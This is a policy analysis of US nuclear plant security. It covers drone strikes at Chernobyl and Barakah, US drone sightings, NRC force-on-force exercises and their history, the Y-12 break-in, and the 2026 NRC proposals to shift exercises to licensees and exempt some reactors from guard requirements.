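In the early hours of 14 February 2025, a drone hit the New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl, the steel structure over the reactor that exploded in 1986. According to the IAEA's *Update 280* (2025), the drone made a large hole in the roof and started fires that smouldered for more than two weeks. No radioactive material escaped.

The structure exists to keep such material in and to protect the ruined reactor from external hazards, according to the IAEA's *Update 289* (2025), issued while engineers were making temporary repairs. An IAEA mission later found that the structure had lost its primary safety functions, including confinement, although Nuclear Engineering International reported no permanent damage to its load-bearing parts. Munster (2025), in *Chernobyl radiation shield isn't working after Russian strikes, UN warns*, attributes the attack to Russia and reports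 that the structure was part of a €1.5 billion programme. The roof still needed repair in April 2026.

The site is still in danger. The IAEA's update of late November 2026 recorded 91 drone alerts at Chernobyl, with drones within 100 metres of a spent fuel store. Cook (2026) reported in *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* that dips in the grid earlier that month had started emergency generators at several facilities in the zone around Chernobyl.

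On 17 May 2026, a drone struck Barakah, a working nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. Three drones had crossed the country's western border, and the armed forces intercepted two. The third set fire to an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and unit 3 lost its external power. It ran on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours (Arms Control Association, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the attackers had "carefully targeted" the plant and "knew exactly what they were doing" (Kurdistan24, *UAE Nuclear Plant "Carefully Targeted" in Drone Attack*, 2026). He told the UN Security Council that a direct hit could have released a substantial amount of radioactivity.

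It is unclear how the American rule would classify such an attack. The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, a summary of that Security Council meeting, refers to Iranian drones, and the US representative accused Iran of acting directly or through proxies. The Emirates blamed pro-Iran militias in Iraq, according to Milli Chronicle's *IAEA Warns UAE Nuclear Plant Strike Breached Key Safety Principles* (2026). A foreign government, a militia it supplies and a militia acting alone could all send the same three drones, and the plant would need the same protection in each case.

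Russia's delegate reminded the meeting that the United States and Israel had struck nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025. The delegate had an obvious interest in changing the subject, but states do now attack nuclear sites openly, and nobody expects an operator to resist attacks of that kind.

An IAEA team visited Barakah in October 2026, reviewed how the plant and the country coped after the drone strike, and praised the response, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). The team recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient and coordinating safety and security better. The review is good evidence that the operators could handle a loss of external power, but it doesn't show whether the Emirates could stop another three drones.

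### Why numbers favour the attacker

Suppose that a country's air defences stop each drone with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ drones gets through is then

$$1 - p^n$$

With an invented $p$ of 0.9, this is 10% for one drone, 27% for three and 65% for ten. Raising $p$ to 0.99 lowers the ten-drone figure to just under 10%. Assuming independence favours the defence, because one busy with the first five drones may do worse against the next five. Airliners are hard to obtain in quantity, but a group that can build three drones can probably build ten.

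Drones also make detection and delay harder. The guards at the invented plant needed 300 seconds to respond, and fences, walls and doors gave them that time. These barriers don't slow a drone, which at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in 300 seconds. A useful alarm would therefore have to come from well beyond the plant's own land, and the guards would then need something that could bring the drone down.

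A drone that gets through may achieve very little, because small drones cannot carry much and a power reactor's containment is thick concrete. More exposed equipment, such as transformers, power lines and fuel tanks, is outside, where the Barakah drone struck. Losing it need not endanger the public. If cooling works with either the grid or the diesel generators, attackers have to disable both to stop it. But once a drone has cut off the grid, an armed team on the ground has only the diesels left to disable in that target set. The people planning a plant's defence would have to consider the two attacks together, even if a drone alone looks harmless.

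### Drones over American plants

Operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near US nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026, or fewer than three a month, according to Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*. In one case, five drones came within 100 feet of the reactor at River Bend in Louisiana.

The NRC's log has details of some of these events. On 19 December 2025, a drone hovered over the cooling-water intake at the Dresden plant in Illinois, left, came back and left again. At Millstone in Connecticut, guards watched four drones, each three or four feet across, fly back and forth over the site for less than five minutes. At Byron in Illinois, drone activity lasted from about 23:10 on 24 March 2026 until 01:30.

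None of these drones attacked anything. Most of those in the log had flashing or coloured lights, which someone trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to use, and some sightings may be mistakes. In February 2026, a contractor reported a drone 25 to 30 feet above Three Mile Island, but guards and state police looked for it and could not find it. The log lists the cases as unresolved, so they show at most that unidentified people can fly drones over these plants and leave.

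*Mysterious drones spotted flying over nuclear power plant* (Hooper, 2026) described at least seven drones near the Gösgen plant in Switzerland in July, despite a no-fly zone. The plant's head of communications called the threat from drones "negligible". The World Nuclear Association's *Statement on drone attack near the Barakah Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) stressed that the plant had suffered no direct damage and that its emergency procedures had worked. Both statements are reasonable about whether one small drone can break open a reactor, but they are less reassuring about an attack by ten drones on everything around the reactor.

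### Are drones in the profile?

The public text of the DBT includes bombs in land vehicles and boats, but nothing that flies. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC never required defences against air attacks by jets or drones. The secret adversary characteristics documents might still include a small drone that a ground team uses for scouting, and outsiders would not know.

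NRC staff studied commercially available drones and concluded in 2019 that they exposed no significant vulnerability to radiological sabotage or theft. This is convincing for scouting, because the design basis threat already assumes attackers who know the plant and may have an accomplice inside. But the study predates the strikes at Chernobyl and Barakah, and it did not cover military drones. Lyman now counts drones with advanced military capabilities among the technologies that he says are increasing the threat even more profoundly than the September 11 attacks did. He is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but events in Ukraine and the Gulf support his view of drones.

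Federal law would limit what guards could do about drones even if the NRC added them to the design basis threat. It treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a crime. In 2018 Congress gave the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security power to disable threatening drones, but did not extend it to private guards. In the incidents above, the guards watched, sometimes raised their alert level, and called the police, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

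This is a good reason not to require licensees to shoot drones down, but it doesn't justify leaving drones out of the design basis threat, because a licensee can put a cage around a transformer or move a fuel tank under cover without interfering with an aircraft. The NRC took much the same approach to truck bombs in 1994. Public Citizen made a similar argument for steel shields against airliners and lost. Protecting a few outdoor items against a small drone should cost much less than shielding a whole plant against a jet, though the cost would rise quickly if the specified drone were a military one.

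As drones spread to militias and criminals, the 2007 wording about foreign militaries will cover fewer of them. Drones outside the enemy exclusion could still be left out of the DBT, because the NRC could decide that a private force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against them. The licensee's duty would then be the same as before, but for a different reason.

### Testing the state's part

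Making the state responsible for a threat protects a plant only if the state has a plan for that threat and has tested it. The American arrangement is fairly clear on paper. According to CRS, the NRC sets security requirements inside a plant's boundary, while the Department of Homeland Security has broad responsibility. GAO adds that the NRC works with that department, the FAA, the FBI and local authorities on an integrated response. The exercises of 2002 and 2006 rehearsed who would call whom, whereas a licensee has to face a mock attack on its own site.

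The drone log is an accidental test of the telephone part of the plan. At Braidwood in Illinois, on 14 September 2025, the licensee reached the police and the FBI about two drones, but nobody answered at the FAA. At Three Mile Island, the state police received the report almost two hours after the sighting. This is limited evidence, since nobody was under attack and the FAA does not defend plants. But a drill could reveal an unanswered telephone before an emergency, at very little cost.

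Barakah was a harder test, and the state did have real defences there. They stopped two of the three drones. Three drones are too few to estimate a success rate, but the one that got through showed that the plant's own preparations were still necessary. In the United States, al Qaeda's planners decided against attacking a nuclear plant near New York partly because they thought that the airspace around it was protected. Lyman points out that it wasn't, so the plant was protected in part by a mistaken belief that any attacker could have corrected by checking.

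Some improvements don't depend on settling who is responsible for defending against the attacker. In June 2026, Grossi suggested re-examining how plants' external power lines are laid out, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026). Lines that approach a plant from different directions are harder to cut with one strike. But many of them belong to grid companies, which are neither licensees nor armies, so a government that wanted the lines moved would first have to assign someone that duty.

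## What mock attacks show and what they leave out

Officials have rehearsed the state's part of a plant's defence mostly in tabletop exercises, but the licensee's guards have to defend against mock attacks. In these force-on-force exercises, a trained team tries to reach a plant's target sets and the guards try to stop it. The NRC has run them since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). They come closer than anything else to directly measuring whether a plant can defeat its DBT. In April 2026, the commissioners decided that licensees should eventually run the exercises themselves while the NRC watches.

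### From planning to scoring

The NRC staff described the procedure in a background paper for that decision. Inspectors spend two separate weeks at the plant. In the first, they tour the site, study the guards' written strategy and use a model to play out attacks. With advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they choose target sets and write scenarios aimed at the weak points they found. The mock attackers then turn each scenario into a detailed plan.

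The inspectors approve the plan and give it to the licensee, because some of the licensee's staff have to arrange the simulations and prepare instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. The licensee can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the DBT. Meanwhile, the attackers rehearse. All this takes two weeks, or three weeks from 2027.

In the second week on site, the two sides fight with weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and wear sensors that register hits. Controllers decide the effect of simulated explosives. Another shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise. The defenders know that an attack will come within a period of several hours but are not supposed to know the scenario.

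The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 defines four results. An exercise is "effective" if the guards carry out their strategy successfully, "marginal" if the attackers destroy part of a target set, and "ineffective" if the guards' strategy fails and the attackers destroy a whole target set. It is "indeterminate" if serious problems with the exercise make it impossible to tell who won. At the invented plant where a safety function needs component C and either A or B, attackers who destroyed only A would produce a marginal result.

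The DBT limits the attackers to the weapons, tactics, number of people and amount of explosives in its profile, according to GAO. The exercise also doesn't directly test the police or other outside forces, since the guards only simulate calling them. An effective result therefore shows that the plant's own guards beat one attack from the profile, on a day they were expecting it.

GAO's auditors saw that this limit can also change how guards behave. In two of three mock attacks at one plant, guards left their outdoor firing positions and moved inside once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT specified. Those positions covered a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. The guards could be sure that nobody else was coming in the exercise, but in a real attack, another attacker might have come through the gap. The NRC's inspectors recorded this as a problem.

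### 27 failures at 57 plants

The exercises of the 1990s were part of the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation programme. According to Lyman, inspectors had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. At 27 of them, or 47%, the guards could not stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. The owners had strengthened their security before the tests, and Lyman describes the attacker profile at the time as a team of three.

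Nearly half of the tested plants lost to attackers within the profile, whom they already had a duty to defeat. Checking fences, alarms and training records one by one would probably not have revealed these failures, and that remains the best argument for holding the exercises.

The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998. Lyman says the industry, embarrassed by the results, had pressed for the cancellation. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision until the dissenters went to the press. The NRC then reinstated the programme but began reviewing it and planning new rules.

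NEI proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular.

The NRC suspended the exercises after the September 11 attacks and relaunched them in November 2004, just after the new DBT took effect. It also began testing each site every three years instead of every eight. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the NRC to keep the three-year interval, report the results to Congress annually, and mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

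The industry had already created such a conflict by choosing Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. In September 2004, GAO told a House subcommittee that this raised questions about the attackers' independence, and noted that DOE had accused the company of cheating in earlier exercises. One of those exercises took place in June 2003 at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. DOE's inspector general reported in January 2004 that guards there had seen computer simulations of the attacks shortly before the exercise.

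### Results since then

Licensees now lose much less often. In 2025, the NRC held 33 exercises in 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel plant. Thirty exercises were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

The two failures in 2025 may have been at the same site, so at most 11% of inspections that year included a failure, compared with 47% of plants in the 1990s. The mock attackers are also more numerous and better armed now, so this looks like a real improvement. Lyman agrees that performance has improved significantly, but adds that 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. Based on the NRC's figures, the rate seems to be near the lower end of that range. If there were about 18 inspections every year, eight failures in eight years would mean that at most 5.6% of inspections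 included a failure.

The results are more informative about the industry than about any single plant. Suppose that a plant would lose one in five attacks of the kind the inspectors stage. It would lose at least one of two exercises with probability

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

so it would probably pass the whole inspection. With only one exercise per inspection, the chance of exposing the weakness falls to 20%. Over nine years, or three inspections, the chance is 74% with two exercises each time and 49% with one. The calculation assumes that the plant doesn't change and that the exercises are independent. In practice, inspectors look for the weakest point, which should improve their chances of finding it.

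The NRC gave every ineffective exercise in those eight years a "green" rating, its lowest level of significance, even though these exercises ended in simulated meltdowns. The rating determines how much extra oversight a plant receives, and the licensee has to correct the problem whatever the rating. A plant could therefore fail the NRC's most realistic test of its security without drawing further regulatory action, provided it dealt with the cause.

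### What the auditors saw

For its 2006 report, GAO watched three inspections at two sites. During a safety walk before one mock attack, an employee made gestures that may have revealed to the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening. In another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up position inside the protected area. GAO could not establish that either lapse changed a result. However, many people had access to the scenarios, and the main protection against leaks was a signed promise of secrecy.

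The timing was also fairly predictable. The NRC gave sites 8 to 12 weeks' notice, followed the same pattern of day and night attacks in each inspection GAO watched, and usually attacked soon after the agreed period began. Some notice is unavoidable when mock attackers carry realistic weapons through a working nuclear plant. But a guard who expects an attack at about eight o'clock is more alert than one halfway through an ordinary night shift, so the exercises probably make detection look better than it is.

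Exercises also stopped as soon as the guards won. If they won at the outer fence, inspectors learned nothing about the guards inside the buildings, who would matter most against a stronger attacker. NEI itself suggested letting the attackers go on to challenge each layer of the defence. The NRC thought this worth considering but first had to work out how to do it.

Other faults made the results hard to interpret. One site used volunteers without a security background as controllers, and its laser equipment worked badly. Attackers reached their targets in two of the site's three exercises, but nobody could be sure whether guards had "killed" them first. The site had also left the control room and the spent fuel pool off its list of targets. The NRC concluded it could not validate the site's strategy, and its inspectors stayed until the licensee had installed more equipment.

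The licensee then spent $37 million in six months. It raised ground-level firing positions, demolished buildings that could hide attackers, and put more guards and cameras inside. GAO watched the second inspection, in which the site defended itself adequately. The NRC had already approved the site's new security plan, so the first exercise exposed weaknesses that a review of the documents had missed.

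### An option to test beyond the profile

GAO mentions that the commissioners had recently approved exercises with attackers who exceed the DBT. An inspection typically had three mock attacks, and licensees who had clearly won the first two could volunteer for one of these exercises.

Such a test could have checked the "graded reduction in effectiveness" that the NRC expected against attackers beyond the DBT. Adding a few attackers at a time would have shown whether a particular plant's defence weakened gradually or collapsed. It would also have discouraged guards from leaving their posts once they had counted as many attackers as they expected.

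It is unclear whether any licensee ever volunteered. The NRC's report for 2025 describes exercises only against the applicable DBT, and by 2014 the agency had cut the exercises per inspection from three to two, removing the one that the option seems to have been meant for. Licensees had little reason to take part. GAO mentions no regulatory credit for winning, and a loss would have left the licensee with a known weakness that it had no duty to fix. An option that depended on volunteers was therefore unlikely to produce much evidence about threats outside the profile.

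### Three protesters at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building where the United States stores much of its weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans on its outside wall, splashed it with blood and struck it with hammers. They had no guns or explosives and did not get inside.

DOE's profile for such sites included far more capable attackers. DOE's inspector general investigated the break-in and published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex* that August. The inspector general found that sensors had detected the intruders, but a camera that guards needed to check the alarm had been out of order for about six months. Guards had become used to frequent false alarms. Some people inside the building heard the hammering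 and took it for maintenance work. When an officer reached the intruders, the response was slow and inadequate.

At Y-12 the sensors worked, but the guards didn't assess the alarms properly, so their weapons and training hardly mattered. A stronger attacker profile would not have helped, because attackers matching DOE's existing profile would have carried explosives and benefited from the same broken camera and slow response.

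The protesters differed from the profile in that they meant no violence and were willing to be arrested, but the guards could not have known this from an alarm. The break-in was a failure against a threat within the profile, so it is little evidence of how Y-12 would have coped with, for example, a new kind of weapon.

Mock attacks are poorly suited to finding this kind of failure because people who know that a test is coming can repair cameras, brief the guards and take alarms seriously for a week. Routine inspections are more likely to find it. In its 2006 report, GAO describes one at an NRC-licensed plant where several alarms failed a test and the site then declared its whole intrusion detection system inoperable. At another plant, inspectors found that when items set off a metal detector, guards routinely let people carry them into the protected area unchecked. An unannounced test on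 an ordinary night would work better still, but surprising guards who carry loaded weapons would be dangerous.

The inspector general also criticised federal oversight. Officials at the site had known about the backlog of repairs but had not felt able to make the contractor fix it. They told investigators that under DOE's approach to its contractors, they were supposed to keep their "eyes on, hands off".

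### The decision of April 2026

By the start of 2026, the NRC had begun running one exercise per inspection instead of two, while also inspecting an exercise run by the licensee. In February, its staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the NRC run two exercises in a single visit and no longer observe a licensee's exercise separately. The staff argued that one exercise may end quickly, involve only a few of the guards or test only one line of attack.

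The commissioners chose an option that the staff had not offered but that NEI had recommended in July 2025. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April, they kept a single NRC exercise for the 2026–2028 cycle and ordered the NRC to transition after that to observing one licensee-run exercise.

| | Until the end of 2025 | 2026–2028 cycle, as approved in April | After the 2026–2028 cycle |
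|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises run by the NRC in each cycle | Two | One | None |
| Exercises run by the licensee and observed by the NRC | One | One | One |
| Who writes the scenario for the NRC's exercise | NRC | Licensee, if it wishes, with NRC approval | No NRC exercise |
| Does the NRC label the result effective or ineffective? | Yes | No, once it has made the change | No |

The NRC justifies the change partly by saying that licensees' security programmes have matured and that inspectors find fewer weaknesses than they did 20 years ago. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources. Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the agency's reactor office, told Nuclear News that licensees would make the scenarios more realistic because "they know their facilities better than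 we do". He said the NRC would still choose the target.

Under the staff's proposal, the minimum time for an inspection with two exercises would fall from about 276 hours to between 144 and 208, depending on who wrote the scenarios. The normal workload before the proposal was a nominal 393 hours, so comparing that figure with the new minimum would overstate the savings.

Lyman objects mainly to the conflict of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and calls them a "stage-managed event". A licensee that designs its own test has an interest in passing it, and may overlook the same weaknesses when it writes the attack as it did when it planned the defence.

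The NRC's exercises have never been fully independent. NEI manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The NRC background paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: a mock attack force under NRC oversight, standard laser equipment that the NRC provides, and scenarios that the NRC writes. According to the paper, none of them applies when the agency observes a licensee's exercise. In their memorandum, the commissioners expect plants to move away from the first two. So the agency's own paper supports Lyman on this point.

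Lyman also calls the decision "legally dubious". Under the 2005 law, the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The NRC could argue that it conducts an evaluation when it watches and judges an exercise that somebody else runs. It could also point out that the law lets it decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary. Both arguments are plausible, but dropping all three safeguards without replacing them would be harder to defend. The staff paper records that the NRC's lawyers had no objection, but the lawyers had reviewed the staff's proposal, which kept NRC-run exercises.

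How demanding licensee-run exercises will be depends largely on a plan that the NRC staff must give the commissioners by June 2028. The NRC could still choose the target sets, send its own advisers to plan with the attackers, or bring in attackers from another company. Such measures might make the exercises nearly as demanding as the current ones.

### Exercises without a result

Ending the labels may matter as much as changing the organiser. The commissioners approved an NRC staff proposal under which an ineffective exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself, although licensees must still correct the weaknesses it reveals. The staff argued that a win-or-lose attitude had led to disputes over scenarios, and that pauses and simulations can distort a result. The industry agreed, saying the change would promote improvements instead of "pass/fail" outcomes.

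One exercise is a poor basis for a verdict on a plant, and a licensee that fears a violation has a reason to argue for an easier attack. But the NRC could have stopped penalising losses while continuing to record them. The staff expected to change the annual report to Congress because inspectors would no longer formally determine the outcome. If the staff make that change, the public will no longer get a figure comparable with the two ineffective exercises in 2025. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to detect without a consistent record of who won.

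The staff also told the commissioners about two changes that did not need their approval. Under the first, a scoring system the industry is developing will cap the number of DBT attributes in any one scenario, so that the attack remains "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". But the NRC already applies that standard when it writes the DBT. If the standard is applied again to each scenario, a plant could win every exercise without ever facing all the DBT's attributes at once.

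The staff's defence is that adding attributes makes a scenario less realistic. DOE uses a similar scoring system, and the IAEA's advice on combining traits in a profile supports the same view. But if the DBT contains combinations that no real group could manage, the NRC could correct the DBT, and the commissioners would at least have to vote on the change.

The second change removes some tactics from live testing. The staff's example is "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross a security boundary. They say these are difficult to simulate and make the contest unfair. An unrealistic simulation is weak evidence, whichever side it favours. But real attackers would look for an unfair advantage, and a route that is hard to test may also be hard to defend. The staff plan to assess such routes in other inspections, but the hours for those are being cut too.

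### Fewer drills for the guards

Licensees run their own training programmes for guards between the exercises that the NRC runs or observes. A rule proposed in June 2026 would cut the number of tactical response drills, which are smaller exercises in which guards practise responding to particular parts of the DBT, from four a year to two (NRC, 2026). It would also require each member of each shift to take part in a full force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year.

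The NRC says licensees have mature training programmes and that full exercises are the most expensive part of them. It expects drills, other training and the plants' systems for correcting problems to reveal any decline. In an NRC announcement, chairman Ho Nieh described the wider proposal as "eliminating unnecessary burden without compromising security".

If a licensee spread participation evenly, about two-thirds of its guards would not take part in a full exercise in a given year. This could matter more at a plant with many new guards, since experienced guards may need less practice. Guards achieved the low failure rate since 2018 under the old training schedule, so although the NRC could cite that rate as evidence that there is room to cut, it doesn't show how guards would perform with fewer drills.

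The proposal also affects the plan for licensee-run exercises, because the NRC intends to rely more on each plant's ability to find its own weaknesses while letting plants practise less often. If licensees adopt the new minimum and performance then gets worse, they will be the first in a position to notice.

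## A proposal to let the profile decide what needs guarding

The DBT's profile of attackers currently determines how strong a reactor's defences must be. Under "Modernizing Security Requirements", the June 2026 proposal that would cut guards' drills, the profile would also determine whether a reactor needs fences, alarms and armed guards at all. A licensee could be exempt from most of the physical protection rules if it showed that the attackers in the DBT could not cause a large enough release of radiation.

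The proposal carries out part of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. Section 5(g) of the order, as the NRC quotes it, directs the agency to revise reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The proposal largely uses the existing DBT to determine which attacks are credible.

### Achievable target sets

Licensees already have to identify their target sets and protect them. The NRC would add a narrower category, the achievable target set, which has to meet three conditions:

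- The attackers in the DBT are capable of disabling the equipment.
- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, nobody could limit the damage in time to keep the release below set radiation doses.
- Losing the equipment would irreversibly lead to a release above those doses.

Reactors that heat up slowly are more likely to meet the condition about time. If a reactor took three days to overheat after losing its pumps, police could probably retake the site and engineers could restore cooling before any release. If it overheated in an hour, there might be no time for either.

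Licensees would have to consider cyber attacks in this analysis and could not assume that their guards would win. They could count on operators to prevent the damage only if the operators had enough time, trained for the task, kept the equipment ready and could work without interference from the attackers. A licensee's obligations would then depend on the result.

| Result of the analysis | Consequence for the licensee |
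|---|---|
| No achievable target set, even without active measures such as alarms, guards or operators' actions | Exempt from the rest of 10 CFR 73.55, the main rule on protecting reactors from sabotage |
| No achievable target set, but only because of active measures | Must have security plans, but can limit them to making sure those measures work against the DBT |
| At least one achievable target set | Must meet all of 10 CFR 73.55 |

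An exempt licensee would not need the barriers, searches, alarm stations, armed responders or mock attacks that § 73.55 requires. It would still have to test staff for drugs, protect its computers and control who may enter. But it could drop psychological assessments and reduce its training on suspicious behaviour to something like the "If you see something, say something" campaign.

The draft is unclear about who has to do the analysis. The NRC describes it as a step for licensees that choose the new approach, but the proposed § 73.55(a)(1) would require each licensee to identify its achievable target sets. The NRC also says that existing plants complying with the current rule would automatically comply with the new one.

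### Reactors that may not need guards

The NRC's best argument concerns reactors not yet built. The designers of today's plants did not consider security at the start, so licensees had to add much of it later. The proposal would require applicants to consider safety and security together and, where possible, solve security problems through design. If no attack could make a reactor release a dangerous dose, armed guards would protect the owner's investment more than the public.

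Such a design also avoids some weaknesses of a guard force, like the slow response at Y-12. A thick concrete vault works whether or not anyone notices the alarm. An exemption would give designers a financial reason to build one, and the vault would also give some protection against attackers outside the profile.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said that the current regulations "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The agency had already published draft guidance in 2024 on alternative security requirements for small modular reactors and reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

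Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff objected to an earlier proposal of this kind to amend § 73.55. In a differing view, they warned that it would create a "pathway for circumventing regulatory requirements" and would rely on human actions in place of design features. The second objection applies to the middle row of the table, where a licensee takes credit for what people do, but not to a full exemption, which has to rest on the design alone.

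Under the proposal, companies with a general licence to store spent fuel could follow a less demanding rule if the store is outside an operating reactor's protected area. They would no longer have to protect the store against the DBT, which the NRC considers appropriate because the fuel is in robust casks and there is no reactor to attack. They also would not have to show that the profile attackers would fail.

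The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The range comes from discounting future savings at 7% or 3% a year, not from uncertainty about how much licensees would save. Nearly all the savings, which average $45 million to $52 million a year, would go to the industry. These figures include changes to drug testing and paperwork, so they are not an estimate of what licensees would save on guards. The NRC's published summary of the analysis does not estimate any change in the risk from attackers, because the agency expects security to remain adequate.

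### One more attacker

A hypothetical small reactor sits in an underground vault and cools itself by natural air flow. The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers can cause a serious release only by blasting through the vault's lid, which takes 55 kilograms of explosives. The profile assumes five attackers who carry 10 kilograms each, or 50 in total. That is not enough to get through, so there is no achievable target set. The lid is not an active measure, so the licensee is exempt and employs no armed guards.

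Six attackers could carry 60 kilograms, and they would get through and finish before the police arrived. For comparison, suppose the guarded plant from the first worked example still defeats 81% of attacks by five people and defeats 75% of attacks by six.

| | Attacks by five people that succeed | Attacks by six people that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded plant | 19% | 25% |
| Exempt reactor | 0% | 100% |

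Against the profile, the exempt reactor is clearly the better of the two. Whether it is better overall depends on the share of attempts, $s$, that involve five people, if all the others involve six. The two plants suffer equally many successful attacks when

$$0.19s + 0.25(1 - s) = 1 - s$$

which gives an $s$ of about 0.80. If more than 80% of attempts fit the profile, the exempt reactor suffers fewer successful attacks, and if less than 80% do, it suffers more. Nobody knows the real share. The calculation also ignores the size of the release, which would probably be smaller at a small reactor.

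The proposal may still be reasonable even if the profile understates the threat, but it makes security depend much more on where officials set the profile. If the NRC underestimates the attackers by one person, the guarded plant's chance of stopping them falls by a few percentage points, while the exempt reactor has nothing left to stop them.

If a thicker lid took 500 kilograms to break through, attackers would need 50 people, and the exemption would hardly depend on the profile. But both lids get the same result under the definition of an achievable target set. The NRC could instead grant exemptions only where an attacker would have to be much stronger than the profile.

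### A profile limited by what guards can do

A more basic reason to want a margin is that the NRC limits its profile to what a private guard force can reasonably face, which may be why the commissioners removed two weapons from it in 2003. That limit makes sense when the NRC uses the profile to decide how good the guards must be, but it is irrelevant to whether a reactor can do without guards.

If one of the omitted weapons could break through the vault, the licensee would still be exempt from having guards because the weapon is not in the profile. The weapon might have been left out because guards could not be expected to stop it, in which case the limits of guards would be part of the reason the licensee was not required to have any.

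The NRC could reply that guards would not have stopped the weapon anyway, so removing them loses little. This is partly true, but guards might have noticed the attackers earlier, called for help or delayed them. A designer can also protect against a heavier weapon by adding concrete, which does not depend on what private guards are allowed to own or do. The NRC could avoid the problem by using a separate, stronger profile for exemptions, based on the threat assessment before anyone adjusts that assessment for what a private force can handle.

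The same gap affects whole methods of attack. The DBT leaves out airliners, and its public text includes no airborne threats, so a finding that a reactor has no achievable target set may provide no evidence about whether it could withstand an airliner or an armed drone. The separate aircraft rule for new reactors could help, but it may lapse in April 2027. The exemption would not remove the duty to plan for large fires and explosions, which is in a different section of the regulations.

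Exemptions could also make the profile harder to change. When the NRC increased the number of attackers in 2003, licensees added guards and barriers to those they already had. If the NRC increased the number in the example from five to six, the exempt licensee would have to build a thicker lid or create a security force from nothing. The licensee would have a strong reason to oppose the change and could use the backfit rule to argue against it, unless the NRC decided that adequate protection required it. The draft does not clearly require an exempt licensee to repeat its analysis when the profile changes.

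An exemption might reveal part of the secret profile. Anyone who knew how much explosive the vault could withstand, and saw that the site had no armed guards, could conclude that the attackers in the DBT carry less than that amount.

### A radiation dose in place of core damage

At present, § 73.55 requires licensees to protect against significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The proposal would require them to prevent a release from any source that would cause doses above the reference values the NRC uses in licensing. In 10 CFR 50.34, the value is 25 rem, both for a person who spends two hours at the boundary of the area the licensee controls around the reactor and for one who stays at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone while the radioactive cloud passes. According to a footnote in that section, 25 rem is a reference value for evaluating designs and is not meant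 as an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

The NRC's reason for the change is that "core damage" may not mean much for reactors without a conventional core, such as those with fuel dissolved in molten salt. A dose limit can apply to any design and also covers radioactive material outside the core.

For a conventional reactor, though, the new objective could make target sets larger. At the invented plant where a safety function needs component C and either A or B, attackers can currently succeed by destroying C. If the containment would keep the dose below the limit after a meltdown, they would have to both destroy C and breach the containment. Guards who lost C but protected the containment would meet the objective, even though the core melted.

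Lyman objects that terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the NRC considering it radiological sabotage. The accident supports his point. About half of the core melted, but the containment held, and official estimates put the highest dose at the site boundary below 0.1 rem, less than 1/250 of the reference value.

The NRC says that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, and most of them probably would do so at first. But under the proposed text, preventing core damage would be one way to comply and no longer a requirement, so Lyman's reading seems correct.

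How much this matters depends on how reliably a containment would hold during an attack. At Three Mile Island, nobody was trying to break the containment or stop the operators from regaining control. A rule against core damage keeps the containment in reserve in case the guards fail or the dose calculation is wrong. Under a dose limit, a licensee could count the containment towards meeting the objective, which would leave less in reserve. The aircraft rule for new reactors also accepts an intact containment, but only for an attack beyond the design basis, whereas the new objective would apply to attacks that licensees must defeat.

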